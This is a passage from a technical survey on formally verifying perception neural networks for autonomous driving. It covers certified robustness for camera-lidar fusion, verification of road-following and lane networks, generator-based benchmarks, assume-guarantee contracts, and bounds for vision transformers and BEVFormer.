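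MMCert keeps a random 9,000 pixels of the colour image and 1,000 of the depth image, hides the rest and runs the network. It repeats this 100 times and takes a majority vote for each pixel. If an attacker changes only a few pixels, many of the random selections contain none of them. Let ρ be the probability of such a selection. The attack can change the share of votes for each class by at most 1 − ρ, so the result is safe if

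p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

where p_A is the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. If an attacker changes 20 pixels in each image, ρ is about 0.65, so the winner needs a lead of 0.70.

Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so ρ must be at least 0.5. With these settings, no certificate can cover more than 31 changed pixels in each image, which rules out even a patch of 6 by 6 pixels. Estimating the probabilities from only 100 samples lowers the limit further.

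The earlier method, randomized ablation, draws pixels from both images as a single pool, so it keeps about the same share of each. MMCert can set the share for each image separately, and it gave better certified results on the road images for every combination of changes tested. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fewer pixels from the sensor an attacker can change more easily, provided accuracy without an attack does not fall.

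### Whether fusion makes a system more robust

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. Their results support this for CLOCs when the distance changes. For rotation, the comparison depends on the thresholds. At ±20°, CLOCs beats SECOND with a confidence threshold of 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.5, SECOND is certified in every scenario and CLOCs in only 68%. Confidence scores from different detectors may not be comparable, so a common threshold can favour one of them. In the main results, SECOND also has higher certified IoU at ±15° and ±20°.

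Fusion should still help, because the sensors fail for different reasons. In the simulated scenes, MonoCon missed a car that CLOCs detected, possibly because nearby objects had a similar colour. SECOND had trouble where benches or grass were near the car.

The proof can be easy when an attack leaves one sensor untouched. Suppose a system reports a car whenever its camera detector or its lidar detector does. If the lidar detector reports a car and its input is unchanged, no change to the camera image can make the system miss that car. But the system also reports every false car that the camera detector reports. Requiring both detectors to agree avoids this, but then an attack on the camera alone can hide a real car. A network trained to combine the sensors may follow neither rule. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an attack on the camera alone undermined a fusion system.

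The certificates also become stronger when one input is fixed. In the example for COMMIT, ε falls from 1 to 0.6 if only the image changes. With MMCert's settings, the theoretical limit rises from 31 changed pixels in each image to 322 if the attacker can change only the depth image. If the attacker can change only the colour image, the limit rises to just 35, because the network receives nine times as many colour pixels as depth pixels.

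A physical change often affects both sensors. When a car turns, its camera image and its lidar returns both change, and Huang and colleagues cite an attack designed to hide an object from camera and lidar at once. A certificate for changes to one sensor at a time does not cover these cases.

Recent tests confirm that a second sensor can harm performance. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes corrupted input from one sensor as a recurring cause of failure in camera-lidar segmentation. Sensor faults and calibration drift reduced panoptic quality, a combined measure of segmentation and object recognition, by 5 to 16 points in leading systems. A network that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for an existing method.

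Radar fusion shows a similar imbalance between sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera had a strong effect, while the radar attacks it tried had little. It proposes checking whether the sensors agree and, if necessary, relying on only one of them. A proof would then also have to cover this check, including inputs where a tiny change makes the system switch from one sensor to the other.

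## Proofs about part of a pipeline: lanes, road direction and distance to obstacles

To stay in its lane or keep its distance, a car needs only a few numbers from each camera image, such as the direction of the road or the gap to the vehicle ahead. Networks that output these numbers directly have no candidate boxes, so their output is easy to specify. But their input is still a full image, and nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in pixel values. Researchers have therefore worked on smaller problems. Some verify only the network's last layers, some replace the camera with an image generator that has a handful of inputs, and some divide the system and verify each part separately.

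### The last layers of a road-following network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network Audi developed that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. It acts as a standby for the main system. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

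To express the condition about the road, they trained a second network, which they call an input property characterizer. It reads the neuron values in a layer close to the output and answers yes or no to the question of whether the road bends to the right. Let v be the values in that layer, h(v) the characterizer's answer and g(v) the steering that the remaining layers compute from v. The verifier has to show that

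no v in S has both h(v) = yes and g(v) = far left

This proves the property for the whole network if S contains every v that an image can produce and the characterizer is right. The verifier does not have to analyse the earlier layers, which perform most of the computation.

A suitable S is hard to find. Bound propagation from the pixels gives a sound S, but if every pixel may take any value from black to white, S also covers images with no texture. Cheng and colleagues report that this always led to counterexamples so far from real camera images that experts rejected them. They therefore ran the network on its training images, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values, and used these ranges as S.

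The ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, and the steering output is the first value minus the second. The ranges alone allow any output from −1 to 1, while the recorded differences limit it to between −0.1 and 0.1.

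With these limits, a solver for mixed-integer linear programs proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. It could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on there. That property would be more useful, because a car that drives straight on also leaves the road. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this proof failed mainly because of the network itself. Their paper gives neither the network's size nor the run time.

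For some conditions, the method failed before the proof began. A characterizer that had to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. A network trained to output a waypoint tends to discard information it does not need for that task, so its last layers may no longer encode whether another car is there. If they do not, the network also cannot adjust its waypoint to avoid that car.

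### What the run-time monitor catches

The proof is conditional, since a new image may produce neuron values outside the ranges recorded from the training images, which came from one segment of the German A9 motorway. Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the values with these ranges while the car is driving and raises a warning if any value falls outside them. The comparison takes little computation and checks exactly the assumption about S that the proof needs, so the proof applies to any frame that raises no warning.

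The paper reports no test of the monitor, so it is unclear how often it would raise an alarm on ordinary roads. For a rough estimate, assume the images are independent samples from the same roads. The chance that a new image falls outside the range recorded for one neuron over n images is then at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.02% for 10,000 images. With 100 neurons, up to 2% of frames could trigger an alarm, or one every two seconds at 25 frames per second. Wider ranges would cause fewer alarms but make the proof harder.

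The monitor does not check whether the characterizer is right. The proof assumes that the characterizer classifies every training image and every new image correctly. If it does make mistakes, Cheng and colleagues' guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that the road bends to the right and the characterizer misses it. This also requires the network to behave safely on the training images that the characterizer gets wrong.

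This figure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If 5% of frames show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses 20% of those frames, γ is 1% and the guarantee holds with 99% probability. But the guarantee is needed only for frames that show a bend, and the proof doesn't cover 20% of them.

These mistakes are also likely to coincide with steering errors, because the characterizer and the steering output use the same earlier layers. If a repaired strip of tarmac makes those layers respond as they would to a left-hand bend, the characterizer outputs "no" and the network steers left. The neuron values are ordinary, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the error doesn't contradict the proof. A separate way of detecting bends, such as a map, would be a better check on the network.

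Developers also keep retraining their networks, which invalidates the old proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) addresses this problem for a one-tenth-scale vehicle that drives by camera. It also verifies only the layers after the convolutions, largely because verification tools could not handle more. The original proof stores limits for the values in each layer, and after retraining, the program checks whether the new network's values stay within them. For four successively tuned versions, this check always took less than a tenth of the time of the original proof. The time saved depends on retraining changing the network only slightly, since a network that exceeds the stored limits needs a new analysis.

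### Lane-detection networks

No published proof appears to cover a complete network that outputs lane lines. One of the closest results, for Audi's network, concerns a waypoint and covers only the last layers. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes an attempt to design and train a camera-based navigation network with verification in mind, using a custom dataset and logical constraints during training. It concludes that making such networks easy to verify is still an open problem for driving.

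For lane lines, *Certified Control* (2021) checks the network's output instead of verifying the network. Its example is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane-finding network has about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. A monitor uses classical computer vision, mostly simple filters, to compare the proposed lane lines with the camera image. In most cases it accepted good lines and rejected bad ones, although the experiments were not exhaustive.

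The advantage is that safety then depends on a much smaller program. Even on a model racing car that found lanes without machine learning, the lane-finding code was three times as long as the monitor's three vision checks combined. *Certified Control* argues that a formal proof about the monitor is more achievable than one about a learned lane detector. Such a proof would show that the filters and comparisons work as intended, but not that they always recognise a bad line. On a road with old and new markings, for example, a filter for bright stripes may detect both, and the monitor could accept a line that follows the old ones.

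### An image generator in place of the camera

A generator turns a few numbers into an image. Joining it to the perception network produces a single network with few inputs, and a verifier can divide their ranges into small pieces. The specification is also easier to write, because one of the inputs can be the distance to an obstacle or the vehicle's position.

Two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks use this idea for vehicles and a third uses it for handwritten digits. The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN in 2026:

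| Generated images | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View from a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicle at a chosen distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Distorted handwritten digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 64 | 8 | 0 |

The taxiing network comes from a 2021 paper by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The aircraft moves at a steady speed and has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The generator produces the camera image from four inputs. Two are the aircraft's sideways position p and its heading error θ, and the other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, stand for changes in the surroundings. The controller computes a command from the image.

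Nine tools decided all 60 instances. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, decided only 15, so most of the properties needed some splitting even with four inputs.

The 59 proofs show that within a small region of positions and headings, the network's command stays close to a linear formula. Suppose the formula for one region is −0.7p − 0.4θ with a margin of 0.05. At p = 1 and θ = 0, the command must then lie between −0.75 and −0.65. Replacing the network with the formula and its margin makes the aircraft's movement much easier to analyse. The benchmark does not include that analysis, so the proofs do not establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

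The vehicle benchmark compares the chosen distance with the distance estimated by a second network, the discriminator. Four other inputs control the surroundings, and the images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN's result, while PyRAT missed one counterexample and NeuralSAT missed four proofs. The counterexamples were easy to find, with α,β-CROWN needing at most 0.6 seconds for ten of the twelve.

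A counterexample here means that either the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the discriminator misjudged a correct image, and the benchmark cannot show which. A proof doesn't rule out errors in both, because the discriminator was part of the generator's training and they may have learned the same mistake. If the generator draws every vehicle 20% too large for its distance and the discriminator has adapted to this, their distances agree and the property holds. To learn something about a vehicle's perception network, a developer would have to replace the discriminator with that network and check the generated distances independently.

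### How much of reality a generator covers

If G is the generator, f the perception network and Z the set of allowed inputs, the proof covers f(G(z)) for every z in Z. It covers a real image x only if G(z) = x for some z in Z, which almost never happens. A 64-by-64 grey image is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a generator with five inputs can reach only a five-dimensional surface in that space. Camera sensor noise is enough to move a real image off the surface.

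A proof could still apply to real images close to generated ones. Suppose that f estimates a distance, and that its output can change by at most 1 metre per unit of L2 distance between two images, as with the built-in limits that Massena and colleagues use for segmentation. If two images differ by one grey level in all 4,096 pixels, their L2 distance is 0.25 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so the estimate changes by at most 25 cm. But a shadow that darkens a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 100 grey levels changes the image by an L2 distance of 3.9. If the generator never produces such shadows, the bound allows an additional error of up to 3.9 metres, too much for keeping a safe distance.

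The gap could be measured by searching for the generated image closest to each real image in a sample and recording the distance. This would show which scenes the generator misses, such as wet roads or unusual vehicles. But the proof would then depend on a statistic from that sample.

The digit benchmark reduces the problem by generating only the change to an image. Its generator takes an existing digit and a few numbers that describe a distortion, here a shear that slants the digit. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are presumably the pixels of the unchanged digit, and the other eight vary. Because the generator starts from a real image, only the distortion has to be realistic. A similar generator for driving could add rain or fog to recorded frames. The proof would then cover one scene at a time, as a local robustness proof does.

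### Dividing the system at the estimate

A contract between perception and control is another way to reduce the problem. Engineers first determine how large an error in the estimate the controller can tolerate, and then try to show that the perception network stays within that limit. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes its simplest rule, which has two premises:

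- If assumption A holds, the first component has the property P.
- The second component guarantees A.

The two components together therefore have the property P. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the controller and the vehicle's movement in the first component, which established methods can analyse. It puts the camera and the perception network in the second, which is hard to analyse precisely.

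Take again the car with 0.8 m of room on each side, which stays in its lane as long as its offset d from the centre is no larger than that. In every control step, the controller receives an estimate d̂ and steers so as to remove half of it, while wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by w, at most 0.1 m. The next offset is

d_next = d − 0.5·d̂ + w

If the estimate is wrong by at most e, then d_next is at most 0.5·|d| + 0.5·e + 0.1. For a car at the limit of 0.8 m, this bound is 0.5 + 0.5·e, which stays within 0.8 m if e is at most 0.6 m. The contract is therefore that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.6 m while the car is in its lane.

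Perception has to be accurate only while the car is in its lane, and the car stays in its lane only if perception is accurate. The argument works by induction over the images, so this mutual dependence does not make it circular. If the car starts in its lane, the contract applies to the first image, so the car is still in its lane at the second, and so on.

The controller affects how strict the contract has to be. A controller that removes only a fifth of the estimated offset in each step reacts more gently, but the car then corrects for wind more slowly, so the same calculation allows an error of only 0.3 m. Changing the controller can therefore be easier than improving the network.

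Verifiers can already handle this half of the problem for small systems. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve combines a model of how a vehicle or machine moves, its controller and a safety condition in one network with two to six inputs. The property must hold for all states within a bounded range, and it includes forward invariance: a system in a safe state stays in one. In 2026, three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The inputs are the states themselves, so these proofs do not involve a camera.

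The two halves must also use the same contract. A controller may work in metres while the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a mistake in the conversion would leave two valid proofs that do not together prove the system safe. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property of the whole system, derives what the network must satisfy, and writes this once in a language called Vehicle. Software translates this specification into a training objective, a query for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people.

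### Whether perception keeps its side of the contract

In the lane example, someone would have to prove that the error is at most 0.6 m for every image a camera could take from the lane. This is again a statement about all real images, so the contract reduces what the network has to achieve but does not solve the specification problem.

A local robustness proof can establish the contract for images close to a recorded one. If the network's estimate is 0.2 m off in the recorded image, and a verifier proves that no perturbation within some radius changes the estimate by more than 0.1 m, the error is at most 0.3 m for every image within that radius, and the contract holds for all of them. It could still fail in the next frame, which lies outside the radius.

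Another option is to infer the limit from recorded drives. Suppose the error never exceeded 0.6 m in 30,000 independent frames. With 95% confidence, the contract fails in at most about one frame in 10,000. At 25 frames per second, that allows a failure about every seven minutes, and one can be enough to invalidate the proof. With an error of 2 m in a single frame, the calculation above gives a next offset of up to 1.5 m. Successive frames are also far from independent, so 30,000 frames from 20 minutes of driving are much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent ones. Frames recorded without snow also provide no evidence about the error in snow.

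A monitor is harder to build here than for the neuron ranges of Cheng and colleagues. Their monitor could compare each neuron's value with a stored limit, but a moving car can't calculate the error in its estimate without knowing the true offset. A second sensor can provide a partial check. If the two estimates differ by more than 1.2 m, at least one of them has broken the contract, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

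### Splitting one network

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also be applied within a single network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that uses it to reduce the memory a proof needs. CoVeNN splits a network into parts and runs an existing verifier on one part at a time. The guaranteed output range of each part becomes the assumption for the next.

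CoVeNN begins with rough output limits for each part. If these are too loose to prove the property, it tightens them in up to four rounds. In the paper's example, the first part has two outputs with rough limits of ±5 and ±10. The program searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and gets only ±2 and ±4, so it tries limits in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove these, but the bounds it computes in the attempt give looser limits that do hold. For instance, it may prove that the first output is never below −4, rather than −3. CoVeNN arrives this way at proven limits of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second part.

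The samples here provide only a candidate limit, which the verifier then proves or corrects. The final limits hold for every input in the specification, so no run-time monitor is necessary. This is the main difference from the ranges that Cheng and colleagues took from training images.

Duong and colleagues tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven networks, allowing an hour per property on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Four of the networks are ResNet image classifiers. The other three are autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. For these, the property limits how far the reconstruction may differ from the original input.

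| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parts | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
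| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT and 11 for α,β-CROWN. The other two verifiers failed on the larger networks mainly because they ran out of memory. No tool decided the 42 properties that every version of CoVeNN left open. CoVeNN cannot refute a property because it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

Without the tightening rounds, it proved 45 properties. The rounds raised the number of proofs for the 18-block ResNet from 9 to 18, but added none for the 12-block and 36-block ResNets, where cutting the network was enough for all the proofs found.

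Each cut reduces precision because CoVeNN passes on only one interval per neuron, which loses the dependence between values, as IBP does in every layer. CoVeNN therefore prioritizes few cuts, placed late in the network and at points where few values cross.

The networks are deep but small. The largest has 706,000 parameters, and the ResNets classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. The gain also depends on which verifier CoVeNN uses. With α,β-CROWN, it proved 59 properties, and most of the difference came from the autoencoders. Duong and colleagues found that several of α,β-CROWN's heuristics did not support transposed convolution, which many segmentation networks also use.

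## Vision transformers and bird's-eye-view networks

A convolution multiplies uncertain pixel values by fixed weights, so a verifier can handle it without losing precision. A transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other, which makes its output much harder to bound. Many newer perception networks contain transformer layers, including several of the bird's-eye-view networks that merge images from a car's cameras into one map.

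### How self-attention works

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Self-attention then mixes information between the tokens:

1. Three fixed matrices turn each token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
2. Each pair of tokens gets a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the vectors.
3. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).
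4. The output for token i is the weighted average of all values, Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ.

In self-attention, only the first step, which computes the queries, keys and values, is affine. The second step multiplies queries by keys, the third applies softmax, and the fourth multiplies the resulting weights by the values. In both multiplications, both factors are uncertain. The output then passes through normalization and an ordinary feed-forward network.

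### Products of two uncertain quantities

Suppose an uncertain number x between −1 and 1 affects one entry of a query and one entry of a key, so that q = 2 + x and k = 2 − x. Their product is 4 − x², which lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of q and k, both [1, 3], and returns [1, 9] for the product.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who built one of the first transformer verifiers in 2020, used planes instead of intervals. With L and U for the limits of each factor, their upper plane is

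qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

The lower plane has the same form as the bound that 3DVerifier uses for PointNet's alignment networks. In the example, the lower plane is q + k − 1 = 3, which gives an exact lower bound. The upper plane is 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2x, which can reach 7.

This upper plane is tight on only one side of the curved surface that the product forms. A second one is tight on the other side:

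qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L

Here it gives 5 − 2x, which also reaches 7. The smaller of the two planes never exceeds 5, but the minimum of two planes is not linear, so a verifier cannot pass it on directly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this problem by expressing the combination with a ReLU. For two planes A and B,

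min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

The verifier can now apply the usual linear bounds for ReLU and optimize their slopes. In the example, a slope of 1/2 averages the two planes and gives a bound of 5.

| Method | Bounds on qk |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [1, 9] |
| One plane on each side | [3, 7] |
| Two upper planes combined through a ReLU | [3, 5] |
| True range | [3, 4] |

The error of a single plane can be as large as the width of q's interval times the width of k's. Doubling both widths quadruples the possible error, so loose bounds in one layer loosen the next layer's bounds more than they would in a ReLU network. Each attention score sums d such products, and their errors accumulate.

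### Softmax

Softmax weights sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If their values are 10 and 20, the weighted average lies between 11.2 and 18.8. Bounding each weight separately also allows both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, which widens the range to between 3.6 and 26.4. That range includes results below 10 and above 20, which no weighted average of the two values can produce.

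*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves the dependence between weights by writing each one as a chain of single-variable functions applied to the differences between scores. The resulting sets share coefficients, so subtracting one weight from another accounts for their dependence. The paper states that no sound treatment of softmax for sets existed before, although PyRAT's developers list softmax among the functions their zonotope-based tool supports.

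The exact range of the weighted average is easy to compute when the values are known and each score has its own separate interval. As any one score increases, the average either only rises or only falls, so its extremes occur where every score is at one end of its interval. The average is largest when tokens with high values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. A program can therefore sort the tokens by value and try only about as many combinations as there are tokens. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) also bases its bounds on exact optimization of softmax. In a real network, however, the values are also uncertain and depend on the same pixels as the scores.

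### Layer normalization

Layer normalization rescales the entries of each token by their own mean μ and spread σ:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero, and the network then applies a fixed scale and shift. For example, a token with only two entries, m + a and m − a, where a lies between 0.1 and 1, has mean m and spread a. If c is negligible, the first normalized entry is a/a = 1 for every value of a, but interval arithmetic divides [0.1, 1] by [0.1, 1] and returns [0.1, 10].

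The situation is worse if a can be close to zero. When a changes from −0.01 to 0.01, the output jumps from almost −1 to almost 1, much like the sign function in binarized networks. A verifier can still bound the output, because no normalized entry of a token with n entries can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value. For 256 entries this bound is about 16, which is far too loose for most proofs.

Batch normalization avoids the division because after training it uses a stored mean and spread, which makes it an affine step that verifiers can handle exactly. Developers can also remove layer normalization from a trained model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalization steps in a language model the size of GPT-2 with fixed affine maps during 5,000 further training steps. The model's loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. This was a single run on text, so it is uncertain whether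 a perception network's loss would rise as little.

### From text to images

Most research on transformer verification concerns text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues certified classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, and later work on zonotope methods also used text. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their combined planes on ten sentiment models, including the small language model TinyBERT, with 140 verification tasks each. They report clearly better precision than the 2020 method on most tasks, but their method needs more computation.

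The perturbation sets for text are also easier to verify in one respect. Liu, Zhang and Zhao vary only selected words, each within a small ball around its vector, whereas noise across a whole image makes every token uncertain from the start.

The 2024 work of Shi, Jin and colleagues on general nonlinearities, which is part of α,β-CROWN, extended branch and bound to transformers. Their method can split the range of a product or an exponential function as well as that of a ReLU. In the earlier example, the verifier can split q at 2. If q is at most 2, then x is at most 0 and k is at least 2. With these tighter limits, the second upper plane becomes 2q + 2k − 4 = 4. The first plane gives the same bound in the other half, so one split lowers the upper bound from 5 to the true maximum of 4.

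ReLUs are an unusually favourable case because each one always becomes linear after one split. A product or an exponential usually stays curved however many times the verifier splits it, so the search may never end if the correct class leads by an extremely small margin.

An alternative is to change the network so that it can be verified exactly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and solved the resulting problem with mixed-integer programming. They applied the method to lane departure warning, and theirs is one of the few transformer verification results for a driving task.

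In 2025 and 2026, several groups worked on better bounds or larger language models. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for the products in self-attention. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes from the tool CORA to language models. ZonoGPT, a 2026 method by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, targets large GPT models. Better bounds for attention should also help verify vision transformers, but none of these results is evidence about a camera network.

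### The vision transformer benchmark

The main shared test for images is a VNN-COMP benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team derived from its work on general nonlinearities. It contains two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Both use batch normalization instead of layer normalization.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
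| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | adversarial, radius 2/255 | adversarial with a small IBP term, radius 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

An attention head is one copy of the self-attention calculation with its own matrices. The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. For each network, the benchmark tests whether each of 100 images keeps its class when every input value may change by up to 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

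Ladner and colleagues report the following results for 2026:

| Tool | Proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

The team had removed images that a basic CROWN-like method could verify easily, so these shares are a poor guide to how many ordinary test images a tool could certify. But even a three-layer transformer is difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 instances unresolved, although the images are tiny and the perturbation is only one grey level.

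Larger images are harder to verify partly because they have more patches. Each head compares every patch with every other, producing 16 scores per layer in the first network and 256 in the second. A camera image of 1600 by 900 pixels contains about 5,600 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each head would compute 31 million scores per layer.

### How much ACT's result proves

The team also ran an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random starts, and removed the images for which it found a counterexample. No tool refuted any of the remaining 200 instances. Without a counterexample, the competition cannot penalise a false proof, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score as ACT. The benchmark's developers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

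ACT's verdicts may still be correct, since both networks were adversarially trained and an attack with 1,000 starts had failed on every image. But even if the verdicts are correct, only a check of ACT's bounds could establish that its proofs are valid.

ACT's ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason for caution. Seven were on the distorted digits, where the networks contain sigmoid functions as well as ReLUs. ACT received credit for all 64 true properties there, so the seven penalties were for false properties. In each case, ACT either reported a proof or submitted an invalid counterexample, but the published counts do not show which. The other three penalties were on aircraft collision avoidance. At least two of these must have been for invalid counterexamples, because ACT correctly refuted all but one of the false properties.

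ACT's developers describe a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. This check can reveal an error but cannot rule one out. SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, would be a better test, but its 2026 version has only ReLU networks, so it does not test bounds for attention.

### BEVFormer stage by stage

BEVFormer, a well-known bird's-eye-view network that Zhiqi Li, Wenhai Wang and colleagues published in 2022, detects objects in three dimensions using images from six cameras around a car. At 1600 by 900 pixels per camera, its input has about 26 million values, more than 8,000 times as many as in the vision transformer benchmark.

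The network keeps a top-down grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, with a vector of 256 numbers for every cell. Six layers fill this grid with information from the cameras and from the previous frame. A detection head then predicts bounding boxes from the grid.

| Stage | Main operations | Support in verifiers | What the bounds lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image backbone | Convolutions, some at computed positions | Ordinary convolutions only | Precision at unstable ReLUs and uncertain positions |
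| Lifting to three dimensions | Projection of fixed points into the images | Not needed if the cameras' positions are fixed | Nothing |
| Sampling | Interpolation at computed positions, softmax | Softmax in some tools, interpolation in none of their descriptions | The link between position, weight and feature |
| Attention across cameras | Average over the cameras that see a point | Yes | Nothing in the average itself |
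| Memory of past frames | Sampling from the previous grid | As for sampling | Errors carry over between frames |
| Detection head | Self-attention between object queries, sampling | Self-attention in very small networks | Dependence between queries, weights and positions |

The entries on support come from the developers' descriptions of their tools. In both the 2026 competition and the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, only the descriptions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT mention transformers, although other tools also attempted the vision transformer benchmark. LeCates and Wu's newer bound propagator handles convolutions, batch normalization, ReLU and sigmoid, but its list of operations does not include softmax, division or products of two computed values.

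Layer normalization also makes verification harder. BEVFormer applies it three times to every cell in each of its six layers, or 720,000 times per frame before the detection head.

### Lifting and sampling

For each grid cell, BEVFormer takes four points at fixed heights above the road and calculates where they appear in the camera images. This calculation uses the cameras' positions and angles but no pixel values, so a verifier can treat the results as constants. This assumes perfect calibration. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning a camera by 0.1° shifts the centre of the image by about 1.7 pixels. To cover such errors, the verifier would have to replace the constants with ranges, which requires bounding a division by depth.

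The network reads the image features with deformable attention. It uses the cell's vector to compute softmax weights and small offsets to the projected points, then combines the features at the shifted points using those weights. Computing the weights directly from the vector avoids multiplying queries by keys, but the uncertain positions of the points cause the same problem as the crops in Faster R-CNN.

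Suppose the bounds place the horizontal position between 8.5 and 11.5 on the feature map, and the vertical position in a range of the same size. Interpolation can then use any of five columns and five rows, or 25 feature positions. A simple bound has to cover the lowest and highest feature values at those positions.

A developer can rewrite the interpolation with operations that some verifiers support. At position (s, t), the sampled feature is

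Σᵢⱼ max(0, 1 − |s − i|) · max(0, 1 − |t − j|) · vᵢⱼ

The maxima are ReLUs, and the absolute values can be built from them, but each term now multiplies three uncertain quantities. Like softmax weights, the interpolation weights must add up to 1, and bounding each weight separately loses this constraint.

BEVFusion, another family of networks for camera and lidar, avoids part of the problem. In one well-known version, the camera branch assigns each image feature a probability for each of several depths. It multiplies the feature by these probabilities and places the results at fixed positions along the camera ray. Because the positions are fixed, adding the results up in the top-down grid is an affine step. A verifier still has to bound the softmax that produces the probabilities and their product with the feature. The lidar branch has the usual difficulty that points can move between voxels.

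### Memory and the detection head

BEVFormer stores the grid from the previous frame, shifts it to account for the car's movement and samples from it to update the current grid. For an attack on a single frame, a verifier can treat the stored grid as a constant. But a sticker on the lorry ahead appears in every frame, so the stored grid is uncertain too.

The verifier could use its bounds for one grid as input when it analyses the next frame. If the intervals became 1.5 times as wide with every frame, they would be about 58 times as wide after ten frames. Analysing several frames together would retain more of the dependence between them, but four frames already contain about 104 million input values. NNV's star sets support some recurrent networks, which also reuse earlier results, but they do not support the sampling BEVFormer needs.

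The detection head starts with 900 object queries, vectors that can each produce one box. Self-attention between them computes 810,000 scores in each head of each layer. The queries also sample from the grid at positions the network computes. During training, each labelled object is matched to exactly one query, so the network learns not to produce duplicate boxes and does not need NMS. But a perturbation may still change which query detects a pedestrian, which is the same difficulty that YOLO's candidate boxes cause.

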